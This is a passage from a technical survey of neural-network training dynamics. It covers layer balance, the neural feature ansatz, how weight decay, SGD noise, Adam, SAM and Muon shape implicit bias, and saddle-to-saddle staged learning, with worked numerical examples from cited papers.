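The paper solves the full training dynamics for matrices, assuming whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output. It also shows that the balance condition determines which layer ends up with the task's structure. At the end of training, the mode with singular value s has strength √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in W₁ᵀW₁ and √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in W₂W₂ᵀ. In the four-item example, these formulas give the following similarities between the items' hidden representations, for networks that all compute the same function.

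| λ | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 42.3 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 12.8 |
| −10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 42.3 |

A light first layer (λ = 10) reflects the family tree most strongly, while a heavy one (λ = −10) keeps the items almost unrelated. If the network then learns one more fact about the canary by training only a new set of output weights from zero, it also predicts that fact for the salmon, with strength 0.65, 0.37 or 0.02 as λ decreases. *From Lazy to Rich* reports the same pattern in simulations, where new facts spread to related items when λ was zero or positive but not when it was negative.

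When the output layer is heavy, the criteria for feature learning can conflict. In a network with two inputs and two outputs, trained on modes of strength 3 and 1 with λ = 10, the hidden layer starts near zero and ends with strengths 0.83 and 0.10, so it has learned the task's structure. But the output layer dominates the kernel, so the kernel distance is only about 0.001. When λ = 0, the distance is about 0.06, and the kernel grows about two-thousandfold, which the distance does not measure. *From Lazy to Rich* calls the imbalanced case semi-structured lazy learning. If both layers instead start with large random weights, neither acquires much structure.

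The shape of the network matters too, because a heavy layer's directions are almost fixed and may not contain the solution. Kunin and colleagues show this with a single hidden unit, f(x) = a·wᵀx, whose input weights w are much larger than its output weight a. Training quickly adjusts a to find the best fit along the direction of w, then slowly rotates w. If |w|² exceeds a² by 10 and the target vector has length 1, the fit takes about 0.1 units of time and the rotation about 10. They call this the delayed rich regime. In general, it occurs when the hidden layer is narrower than the input or the output and the heavy layer is on the wider side.

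Exact balance can also stop a network from adapting to a new target. Suppose the target of the scalar network flips from 1 to −1 after training. With λ = 0, the speed 2u(s − u) falls to zero as u does, and the network gets stuck at the saddle. With any other λ, the speed at u = 0 is |λ| times the size of the target, so u passes through zero.

### Why nonlinear networks differ

In linear networks, rapid feature learning requires balanced layers, because an imbalance in either direction makes learning lazy or delays the rich phase. Kunin and colleagues found that in ReLU networks, first-layer weights that are small relative to those of later layers can speed up feature learning.

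The direction of a ReLU unit's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it, and a small weight vector is easy to turn. A step of 0.01 at right angles turns a vector of length 0.01 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 1 by only 0.6 degrees. When the first-layer weights are small, the units therefore change direction quickly. This changes which inputs activate each unit, and so changes the kernel, even though the weights have moved very little. A linear network has no units that switch on or off, so the same rotation leaves its kernel almost constant. When the first-layer weights are large, their directions hardly change in either kind of network, and a ReLU network just reweights a fixed set of features.

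Kunin and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU units, trained on 1,000 examples labelled by a network with three units. They varied the overall scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2 and the imbalance a² − |w|² of each unit from −1 to 1, and averaged the results over 16 random seeds. Test loss was lowest when the overall scale was small and the first-layer weights were small relative to the second-layer weights.

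For deeper networks their evidence is experimental. They divided the first layer's starting weights by a factor α and, in networks without normalisation layers, multiplied the last layer's by the same factor to leave the function unchanged. On an artificial hierarchical classification task, they tried values of α from 0.03 to 10 in a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The network needed fewer examples when the first layer's starting weights were smaller. They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a standard setting for grokking, for up to 30,000 steps. Shrinking only the embedding weights, which make up less than 6 per cent of the total, substantially reduced the time to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new data.

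Differences in feature learning did not always lead to differences in accuracy. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, changing the scale of the filters' starting weights changed how smooth the learned filters were, but all the networks reached similar accuracy. The theory covers only two-layer networks, because in deeper ones each layer's activation pattern affects all the layers after it.

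### The first step of training

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate exactly what one step of gradient descent does to each hidden layer. Their network has random starting weights and an output scaled so that the hidden layers keep changing as the width goes to infinity. The similarity matrix of each layer, averaged over its units, starts as K₀ = XᵀX/D, where the columns of X are the n training inputs and D is their dimension. After one step with learning rate η, the matrix at layer ℓ is

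K_ℓ = K₀ + (η²/n²)·(1² + 2² + ⋯ + ℓ²)·K₀yyᵀK₀,

where y is the vector of targets. The added term has rank one and aligns with the targets, so a single step is enough for feature learning by the strictest criterion.

The coefficient is 1 at the first layer, 5 at the second, 55 at the fifth and 385 at the tenth. At the first layer, only one weight matrix has changed. At the second, the changes to both matrices move the hidden vectors in the same direction, which contributes 2² = 4. The random second matrix also spreads part of the first layer's change into other directions, which contributes the remaining 1.

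Suppose two inputs have targets 1 and −1, and K₀ is the identity matrix, so the inputs start out unrelated. After a step with η = 1, the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is −0.2 at layer one and −0.93 at layer five.

To test whether these features help, Bhandarkar and Hanin applied ridge regression to each layer's similarity matrix. They proved that a layer's learned features multiply every prediction of the original ridge regression by the same constant, which is at least 1. In the example, a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks the predictions for the training inputs from ±1 to ±0.5. With the features of layer one they are ±0.6, and with those of layer five they are ±0.97. Without a ridge penalty there is no shrinkage to undo, so the constant is exactly 1.

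This explains why the features bring no gain when the inputs are isotropic (vary equally in all directions). Feature learning only reverses some of the shrinkage, and for isotropic inputs a ridge penalty equal to the noise variance already shrinks by the right amount. When there are many inputs and no direction is special, that penalty gives the Bayes-optimal estimate, so rescaling its predictions can only make them worse. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that no combination of penalty and step size improves on this estimate in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs grow together, with fewer examples than inputs.

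A gain does appear when the inputs vary more along one direction and that direction helps predict the target. Let the inputs have variance 1 + γ along this direction and 1 along all others. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the direction and the true coefficients, which are scaled to unit length, and let σ² be the noise variance. With half as many examples as input dimensions, their theorem guarantees a gain once ρ²/σ² exceeds 40 for γ = 0.1, 4.5 for γ = 1 and 1.3 for γ = 10. The guarantee holds only while ρ²/σ² stays below an upper limit, which is about 16 for γ = 10. The gain also requires a large step or a deep layer, because η²ℓ³ has to be comparable to D.

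Nonlinear networks again behave differently. Bhandarkar and Hanin note that Ba and colleagues found one step can improve a two-layer nonlinear network's predictions even for isotropic inputs. Bhandarkar and Hanin's own analysis stops after one step, so it does not show whether the early features predict what the network eventually learns.

### The neural feature ansatz

In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz, which states that W₁ᵀW₁ in a trained network is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. Multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the input by its own transpose and averaging over the data gives this matrix. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions that affect the output most. The researchers reported that the relation held approximately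 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers.

In a linear network, the gradient with respect to the input is the same at every input, so the average gradient outer product is MᵀM, where M is the end-to-end matrix. For two balanced layers, the calculation with the four items proves the ansatz with exponent ½. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the proof to L balanced layers. Repeatedly replacing Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ with WₖWₖᵀ gives MᵀM = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so the exponent is 1/L. The first layer of a deeper network therefore reflects the task less strongly. With five layers, the similarity between canary and salmon would be 0.15 instead of 0.37.

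The exponent changes when the weights are not balanced. In the four-item example with λ = 10, W₁ᵀW₁ is nearly proportional to MᵀM, so the exponent is close to 1. For large negative λ, it is close to 0. Tansley and colleagues proved that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, removes the imbalance over time, so the exponent 1/L eventually holds for any initial weights.

The ansatz is a poor test of feature learning, however, because it links the first layer to whatever function the network currently computes, whether or not that function resembles the target. For balanced layers, it holds at every moment under gradient flow, including before training. Even in a five-layer network with ordinary unbalanced starting weights, Tansley and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.915 between the two sides of the relation before training and 1.000 afterwards.

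For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues found a counterexample with two inputs and the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). A network with two ReLU units represents this function exactly, and up to rescaling, the only such representation has W₁ equal to the identity matrix. If the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants, the average gradient outer product is ¼ times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). No positive power of that matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Adding a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but W₁ᵀW₁ then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the ansatz holds with exponent 1.

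## How weight decay, noise and the optimiser change the bias

Tansley and colleagues proved that weight decay balances the layers over time. Weight decay also changes which end-to-end matrix training reaches, as do the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step size and the choice of optimiser. Most of the theorems so far leave these out, because they assume gradient flow and a loss without a penalty. When an ordinary network reaches a simple solution, the cause may therefore be the training procedure rather than the layers. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* between low rank that comes from the path of training and low rank that comes from the objective. Weight decay acts on the objective, while the other three act on the path.

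The one-layer model is again the control, because it reaches the least-norm solution regardless of the noise or step size if training starts at zero and converges.

### Weight decay as a penalty on singular values

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. Consider one mode whose L weights multiply to σ. The arithmetic mean of their squares is at least the geometric mean, σ^(2/L), so the sum of the squares is at least Lσ^(2/L). The two are equal when all the weights have the same size. The same holds for matrices. Balanced layers have singular values σ^(1/L), and no other layers with the same product have a smaller sum of squares. Minimising the penalised loss over the weights is therefore the same as minimising, over end-to-end matrices W,

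loss(W) + λL·Σσᵢ^(2/L).

A matrix with singular values (1, 1) has the same nuclear norm as one with singular values (2, 0), but weight decay penalises them differently at most network depths.

| Layers | Singular values (1, 1) | Singular values (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.76 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

Among matrices with the same sum of singular values, weight decay in a one-layer model penalises a rank-one matrix more than one that spreads the sum over two directions. With two layers the penalty is 2λ times the nuclear norm, so it is the same for both matrices, and with more layers it is smaller for the rank-one matrix. As the number of layers L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, and the penalty approaches λL times the rank. Depth therefore changes the solution under weight decay, unlike in the diagonal networks trained without a penalty.

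Weight decay also turns the origin from a saddle into a local minimum when the network has three or more layers. Suppose the product of three equal weights a is fitted to a target s. Near the origin the loss falls by about sa³ while the penalty rises by 3λa², so the weights shrink whenever a is below 2λ/s. With s = 1 and λ = 0.001, weights that start below 0.002 decay to zero. With two layers, the loss falls by about sa² and the penalty rises by 2λa², so the origin remains a saddle as long as s exceeds 2λ. Results about vanishingly small starting weights therefore do not carry over to three or more layers with a fixed amount of weight decay.

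### One-way jumps in rank

With three or more layers, the penalised loss can have local minima of different ranks. For matrix completion, Wang and Jacot proved in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* that, if λ and the step size are small enough, SGD that samples one observed entry at a time has a positive probability of jumping from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, and zero probability of jumping back.

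SGD jumps to a lower rank by chance. If it draws entries from the same r rows of the matrix for long enough, the last layer's weights for all the other rows receive no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero, leaving a matrix of approximately rank r. Full-batch gradient descent can't jump this way because it uses every observed entry at each step. Weight decay is also essential because without it, the gradient for every entry vanishes at a perfect fit and SGD stops moving.

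The singular-value equation explains why SGD cannot return. If the data pull on a direction with strength g, its singular value σ grows at the rate Lσ^(2−2/L)g, and weight decay shrinks it at the rate 2λLσ. The ratio of growth to decay, gσ^(1−2/L)/(2λ), goes to zero with σ when L is at least three, so a direction that has become small enough keeps shrinking whatever the later draws are. With two layers, the ratio does not depend on σ, and a direction can grow back from any size.

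For a 2×2 matrix, the guaranteed probability of a jump to rank one within T steps is only (½)^T, where T is of the order of 1/(λη) and η is the step size. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. Jumps can be far more frequent than that. Wang and Jacot used these settings to train a three-layer network with 100 hidden units per layer on a 2×2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, 0.25 in the lower left corner and the upper right entry missing. The matrix has rank one if the missing entry is 4. The network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and trained the copies with a smaller penalty and step size so that the copies could fit the data. Copies made before the jump ended at rank two, and copies made after it recovered the missing entry.

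In this example, the penalty does not favour low rank. With three layers, the best rank-two matrix that fits the three observed entries has a penalty of about 5.9λ, while the rank-one matrix that fits them has a penalty of 7.9λ. The rank-one matrix has the lower penalty only with five or more layers. So the noise, not a lower loss, explains the move to rank one.

Greater depth made jumps more likely in a harder version of the experiment, with 0.1 in place of 0.25. All five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did. The practical value is less clear. Wang and Jacot concede that the wait for a jump can be absurdly long, and their proof requires examples to be drawn with replacement, whereas most training shuffles the dataset and uses each example once per pass. If training continues long enough, the rank also falls to one even when the true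 rank is higher.

### Noise and step size in diagonal networks

In a diagonal network, the coefficient of an input is u² − v², and gradient flow keeps the product uv at its starting value α². A gradient step of finite size instead multiplies u by 1 − z and v by 1 + z, where z is proportional to the step size times the gradient for that coefficient. This multiplies the product by 1 − z², so the product shrinks whatever the sign of z. Two steps in opposite directions nearly cancel in their effect on the coefficient, but both reduce the product. Twenty steps with z = ±0.3 reduce the effective starting scale, √(uv), to 39 per cent of α.

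SGD takes many such steps, because the gradients for single examples can be large even when their average is small. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled SGD as gradient flow with random noise. They proved that, with high probability, it minimises the same function as gradient flow but with a smaller scale,

α∞ = α·exp(−2γ·mᵢ·∫loss dt),

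where γ is the step size, mᵢ is the mean square of input i and the integral runs over the whole of training. The more slowly the loss falls, the sparser the solution.

They tested this on 40 examples with 100 Gaussian inputs, of which five affected the target. SGD and full-batch gradient descent used the same step size, the largest for which both converged, and SGD predicted better. They then calculated α∞ from an SGD run that had started at α = 0.01 and ran gradient descent again, starting from α∞. This time gradient descent reached almost the same solution as SGD.

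With large steps, however, the scale can shrink by different amounts for different inputs, and an input whose scale shrinks more has a larger penalty on its coefficient. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyses the discrete algorithms and finds that large steps help SGD and harm full-batch gradient descent. In one experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of them relevant, raising the step size improved the test loss of SGD and worsened that of gradient descent.

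Gradient descent and SGD reach different solutions because their first few gradients differ. With independent inputs, the full-batch gradient at the start is large for the relevant inputs and close to zero for the others. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the scales of the inputs that the sparse solution uses, which penalises those inputs most. The gradient for a single random example is of similar size for every input, so SGD shrinks all the scales together and moves closer to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The effect is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

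Very large steps also make some solutions unreachable. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, is below 2/γ. Training that hovers around this limit and oscillates is at the "edge of stability". A small problem by Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, shows the consequence. It has three inputs and two equations,

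√2β₁ + β₃ = 3.1,  √2β₂ + β₃ = 3.1.

The sparse solution is (0, 0, 3.1), with sharpness at least 6.2, and the dense one is about (2.19, 2.19, 0), with sharpness at least 4.4. With γ = 0.3 the sharpness limit is 6.7, so both are stable, and gradient descent ended near the sparse solution. With γ = 0.4 the limit is 5.0, which rules out every solution with β₃ above about 1.05, and gradient descent ended at a denser one.

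Sanyal and colleagues also found an effect that Even and colleagues had ignored as negligible for small steps. Each step adds a push of about ⅔z³ for each coefficient. Unlike the shrinking of the scale, this push depends on the sign of z. It builds up early in training, when the gradients keep their sign, and largely cancels once the weights oscillate. It can add to the penalty on the relevant inputs or offset it, as it did with γ = 0.3, so large steps do not always harm sparse recovery.

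Noise from small batches does not always help a diagonal network recover the true coefficients. Sanyal and colleagues trained diagonal networks on 48 examples with 768 inputs each, four of them relevant, using a step size of 0.35 for 500 epochs and 0.05 afterwards. Neither gradient descent nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the true coefficients accurately. A modified update that shrank the scale mostly for inputs with small gradients came much closer to them.

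### Adam and label noise

Adding new random errors to the targets at every step keeps the gradients noisy even after the network has fitted the data. This label noise makes SGD drift along the set of perfect fits towards points with a smaller trace of the Hessian H (the sum of the curvatures). For a diagonal network with standardised inputs, this trace is proportional to Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), and its smallest value for given coefficients is proportional to Σ|βᵢ|.

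Adam's separate step size for each weight changes this penalty. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam with label noise minimises the sum of the square roots of H's diagonal entries instead. In the diagonal network, this amounts to Σ√|βᵢ|. Adam's penalty is 2 for coefficients of (1, 1) and 1.41 for (2, 0), while SGD's penalty is the same for both. Two diagonal layers trained with Adam and label noise have the same form of penalty as four diagonal layers with weight decay. In the paper's experiments, Adam recovered sparse coefficients from less data than SGD but did no better in deep matrix factorisation, probably because its penalty depends on individual weights and does not favour low rank.

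### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima. At each step it moves a distance ρ uphill from the current weights, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied SAM for classification with the logistic loss. They proved that it ends in the same direction as gradient descent for a one-layer model. But in a two-layer diagonal network, SAM can reverse the order in which features grow.

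Their analysis uses a single example with positive features μⱼ and equal weights wⱼ in the two layers. After a change of time scale, the coefficient of feature j grows at the rate

rⱼ = 2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n), with n = √(2Σμᵢ²wᵢ²).

Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, where the strongest feature always grows fastest. The uphill move lowers each weight in proportion to μⱼ, so it lowers the strongest feature's weight most, and this has more effect when the weights are small. The table gives the initial growth rates for features of strength 1 and 2.

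| Training | Starting weight | Weak feature | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | any | 2 | 4 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | −1.06 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 0.8 | 1.21 | 0.84 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 2.74 |

If the weights grow, n grows with them, and stronger features come to have the largest coefficient. In a simulation with features 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, ρ = 1 and starting weights of 0.4, each feature in turn had the largest coefficient, from the weakest to the strongest. With much smaller starting weights, all the coefficients shrank to zero.

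The reversal is temporary if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle in one direction. That direction is then the same as for gradient descent, with the largest margin relative to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so a theory of the end point alone would not capture the difference. The proofs about the order in which the coefficients grow cover one example and two layers, though Moon and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations with more data and more layers. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with SAM put more emphasis on faint and background pixels than one trained with gradient descent, but this support is only qualitative.

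### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that has recently become popular for training language models. Before each step, it sets all the nonzero singular values of the update matrix to 1 (approximately, in practice), so every direction in a layer moves at the same speed.

Muon removes the feedback that causes staged learning. In an aligned network with balanced layers, full-batch Muon without momentum keeps only the sign of each mode's gradient, so the mode's weight in each layer grows at a constant speed until the mode reaches its target. With two layers and u₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 3 reaches its target at time √3 − 0.03 ≈ 1.70, and the mode with s = 1 at about 0.97. The modes grow together, and the weaker one finishes first. Reducing u₀ to 0.000001 delays both by only 0.03. The network does not slow down near saddles, because its speed there does not depend on the size of the gradient.

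Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested how the loss of staged learning affects generalisation. Their linear network had seven input sources and seven output domains that shared a 64×64 hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to map each number to a fixed vector that was the same for every domain. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source–domain pairs. SGD and the simplified Muon, which leaves out momentum, both fitted these pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35, and its hidden layer had rank close to 4, the rank of the task. The network trained with Muon had a much higher effective rank and failed on the unseen pairs.

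Noise can bring the order back. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, started from the average of a noisy sign. If a gradient of 0.3 has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, its sign is positive more often than negative, and the average sign is 0.24. For a gradient of 0.1 the average is 0.08. Without noise both signs would be 1, but with noise the average step is nearly proportional to the gradient. For L aligned and balanced layers, and up to a change of time scale, they derived

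du/dt = u^(1−1/L)(s − u).

The exponent is half that of gradient flow, so the order returns but is weaker. The table shows how many times longer the mode with s = 1 takes than the mode with s = 3 to reach half its target, starting from u₀ = 0.001.

| Training | 2 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Full-batch Muon | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Muon with strong noise | 1.7 | 2.5 |

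In simulations of matrix reconstruction, small batches produced sharper delays than this equation predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suspect that this is because their model uses equal noise in all directions, whereas the noise from real batches varies with direction.

The noise also changes the final solution. For a diagonal network with L layers and tiny, balanced starting weights, the averaged dynamics provably minimise Σ|βᵢ|^(1+1/L) among the perfect fits. For the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, this gives β₂ = 2^L β₁, so (β₁, β₂) is (0.22, 0.89) with two layers, (0.12, 0.94) with three, and almost exactly (0, 1) with 20. In a 20-layer test with five nonzero coefficients, full-batch training reached a low loss with a dense solution, while small batches or added noise recovered the true coefficients.

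It is uncertain how far this carries over to practice. Dragutinović and colleagues also used batches, and their Muon-trained network still failed to generalise, so batch noise alone is not sufficient. In a language model with 162 million parameters trained by Jacobs and Burkholz, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank of the weights by 0.6 per cent, a consistent but very small change. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42 per cent across the range of batch sizes.

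### Depth and the training rule

Whether depth causes simplicity therefore depends on the training rule. For the two modes above, adding layers separates the learning times under gradient flow and noisy Muon, but brings them closer together under full-batch Muon. In a diagonal network, depth leaves the limiting solution unchanged under gradient flow with equal starting weights, but makes it sparser under weight decay or noisy Muon.

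Many large models are now trained with Adam or Muon, on small batches and with weight decay. Gradient flow does not describe this training, so the claim cannot be defended for these models by treating gradient flow as the natural baseline and the other procedures as disturbances. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that multiplying layers makes the result sensitive to step size, noise and sharpness-aware steps, none of which changes the limiting solution of the corresponding one-layer model. Whether that sensitivity leads to simpler solutions depends on the procedure.

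## Staged learning in nonlinear networks

A deep linear network learns in stages because the size of each layer sets how fast the others grow. Nonlinear networks also multiply layers, and simulations often show the same plateaus and drops, but a small change to the units can remove them. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a single framework for when stages appear. It describes a layer as a sum over H units,

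f(x) = φ(x; u₁)v₁ + ⋯ + φ(x; u_H)v_H,

where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, vᵢ its outgoing weights, and φ is the function the unit computes. Other layers may come before and after. In a fully connected layer the unit is a hidden neuron. In a convolutional layer it is a filter, or kernel. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, it is an attention head, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others.

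### Narrow networks inside wider ones

In the example with singular values 3 and 1, training paused at a saddle where the network had learned only the strong mode. The loss there was 0.5, the lowest that a linear network with one hidden unit can reach. Zhang and colleagues prove a general result that explains this match. Wherever the gradient of a narrow network is zero, every wider network of the same design has weights that compute the same function and also have zero gradient.

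The simplest construction adds a unit whose weights are all zero. If such a unit outputs nothing, the gradient for its incoming weights contains its outgoing weights as a factor, and vice versa, so neither moves. Other constructions depend on the unit:

- With any unit, copy an existing one and divide its outgoing weights between the two copies.
- With a ReLU unit, whose output doubles when its incoming weights double, the copy's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the original's.
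- With a linear unit, the new incoming weights can be any combination of those already there.

Fukumizu and Amari found the zero unit and the plain copy in 2000, for fully connected networks. The other two constructions are new, and they matter because the saddles that training visited in the simulations were never plain-copy saddles. In linear networks these points are always saddles as long as something remains to be learned. In other networks they are saddles under mild conditions, but some could be local minima.

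Training moves between the saddles along invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Gradient flow also keeps a unit's weights at zero if they start there, and it preserves proportionality between the weights of ReLU units and linear dependence among the weights of linear units. On such a manifold, fewer units could compute the same function, and the smallest number that could is the network's effective width. A linear network with 100 hidden units and weights of rank 2 has effective width 2.

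If a network is at a saddle of effective width 1, a small perturbation that breaks exactly one of the constraints moves it onto a manifold of effective width 2. It must then stay on that manifold until it reaches a point of zero gradient, which is either the next saddle or a solution. Each repetition adds one effective unit. Such paths exist for networks of any depth, but the analysis of whether training follows them covers only two-layer networks and relies partly on approximation.

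### What "simple" means

On this account, a network learns simple functions first, where a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units.

| Network | Weights at a saddle of effective width h | What increases with each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Matrix of rank h | Rank |
| ReLU, fully connected | Units lie along h directions | Number of kinks |
| Convolutional | Kernels span, or lie along, h directions | Number of distinct kernels |
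| Linear self-attention | h heads are large, the rest near zero | Number of heads |

A kink is a place where the slope of the function changes. Each ReLU unit contributes one, and units with proportional incoming weights have their kinks in the same place.

Simplicity in this sense depends on the architecture. The function f(x) = x needs one linear unit but two ReLU units without biases, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The function x² needs one unit that squares its input, but no finite number of ReLU units can reproduce it exactly. The claim that networks learn simple functions first is therefore vague unless the architecture is specified. In simulations of six two-layer architectures, each network paused at a solution that one unit could express, then moved to a solution that needed two units.

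### Separation between directions and between units

Training follows a manifold only if something grows much faster than everything else. Zhang and colleagues found that linear and quadratic units meet this condition in different ways.

With linear units, the strongest mode grows fastest in the weights of every unit, as in silent alignment. If the weights start at scale ε and the two largest singular values are s₁ and s₂, the other components are about ε^(1−s₂/s₁) in size when the strongest reaches order 1. For s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁻⁴, so the weights are very nearly rank one. For s₂ = 2.9 it is 0.63, so the modes are not clearly separated, and reducing the other components to 0.01 would require a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰.

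With quadratic units, whose output is proportional to the square of their incoming weights, the separation is between units, so one can grow large while others are still small. Linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax function of ordinary transformers, behaves similarly because each head multiplies two sets of incoming weights, called keys and queries. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the larger reaches 1 at t = 999, when the smaller is still at 0.009. An initial difference of about 10 per cent has become a factor of more than 100. Linear units grow according to dv/dt = v, which preserves the ratio between them, so the smaller is already at 0.9 when the larger reaches 1 at t ≈ 6.9.

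The gaps between stages therefore depend on the data in a linear network and on the random starting weights in a quadratic one. A linear network also spreads each new mode over all its hidden units, whereas a quadratic network puts each new component into one unit and leaves the rest near zero, which should make the quadratic network easier to prune.

### Testing the two mechanisms

This distinction implies that adding units to a linear network should change little, because the units all grow in the same directions. Adding heads to linear self-attention should matter more, because more random starting values leave smaller gaps between them. If the second-largest head in the example had started at 0.00099 instead of 0.0009, it would start growing rapidly about 10 time units after the largest head instead of 111. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on tasks with three components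 whose strengths were in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓. Extra width had little effect on the linear network's loss curve, while extra heads shortened the attention model's plateaus.

Changing the data should produce the opposite pattern. When all three strengths were equal, the linear network kept its initial plateau but lost the later ones, jumping straight from the zero function to the full solution. The attention model's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear, because its heads still started from different weights. This experiment is the more informative of the two, because if the data alone caused the stages, both networks should have lost them.

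A test on real images supports the linear mechanism and extends it to ReLU units. Two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to tell two MNIST digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The singular value s that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which are harder to distinguish. Since the plateau's length is proportional to 1/s, it should last nearly three times as long for 3 and 5. The second plateau was longer for the harder pairs in both linear and ReLU networks, and each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer. The next section covers why ReLU networks also learn different directions separately, and what rank their weights have when they leave a saddle.

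The theory also predicted a training curve that its proposers had not seen reported. It requires the starting weights to be close to an invariant manifold of low effective width, but they need not be close to zero. A linear network that starts with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation should therefore still learn in stages, and it does. The loss falls exponentially from the start, then shows plateaus and sudden drops. If the starting rank is already as high as the task needs, the loss falls exponentially throughout, even though the network ends with the low-rank weights typical of rich training, so an exponential loss curve is not a reliable sign of lazy training.

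### How long the first plateau lasts

In deep linear networks, the wait before the first drop in the loss grows as the starting weights shrink. The growth is logarithmic with two layers and follows a power law with more. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a corresponding law for networks with smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. Their result applies to networks with a single output, trained by gradient flow on squared error.

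In their set-up the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers start at a scale of about 1. The argument is easiest to follow in a linear chain with one weight per layer. As in the earlier derivation for deep linear networks, each small weight w obeys, early in training,

dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the product of the large weights and Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and target. Integrating from ε up to a fixed small threshold ϑ gives the time to escape:

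- (ϑ − ε)/(κΓ) for r = 1,
- ln(ϑ/ε)/(κΓ) for r = 2,
- (ε^(−(r−2)) − ϑ^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)κΓ) for r ≥ 3.

With κ = Γ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1, these formulas give the following times.

| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

By the theorem, the nonlinear network's waiting time has the same dependence on ε, up to constant factors. The exponent depends on r, the number of small layers, rather than on total depth. A ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic waiting time, like a two-layer linear network, and one with a single small layer has almost none. When every layer is small, r equals the depth and the law reduces to the one for linear networks. The case r = 1 is consistent with the earlier finding that a transformer learned modular arithmetic faster when only its embedding weights were smaller.

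The proof has to replace the conservation law on which the linear theory depends. Rawal and DeWeese showed that for an activation σ, the difference between the sums of squared weights in adjacent layers changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. This quantity is zero for a linear unit and about −⅔z³ for tanh, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. Therefore, while the signals are small, the layers stay almost balanced, the large layers barely change, and the network behaves like the chain.

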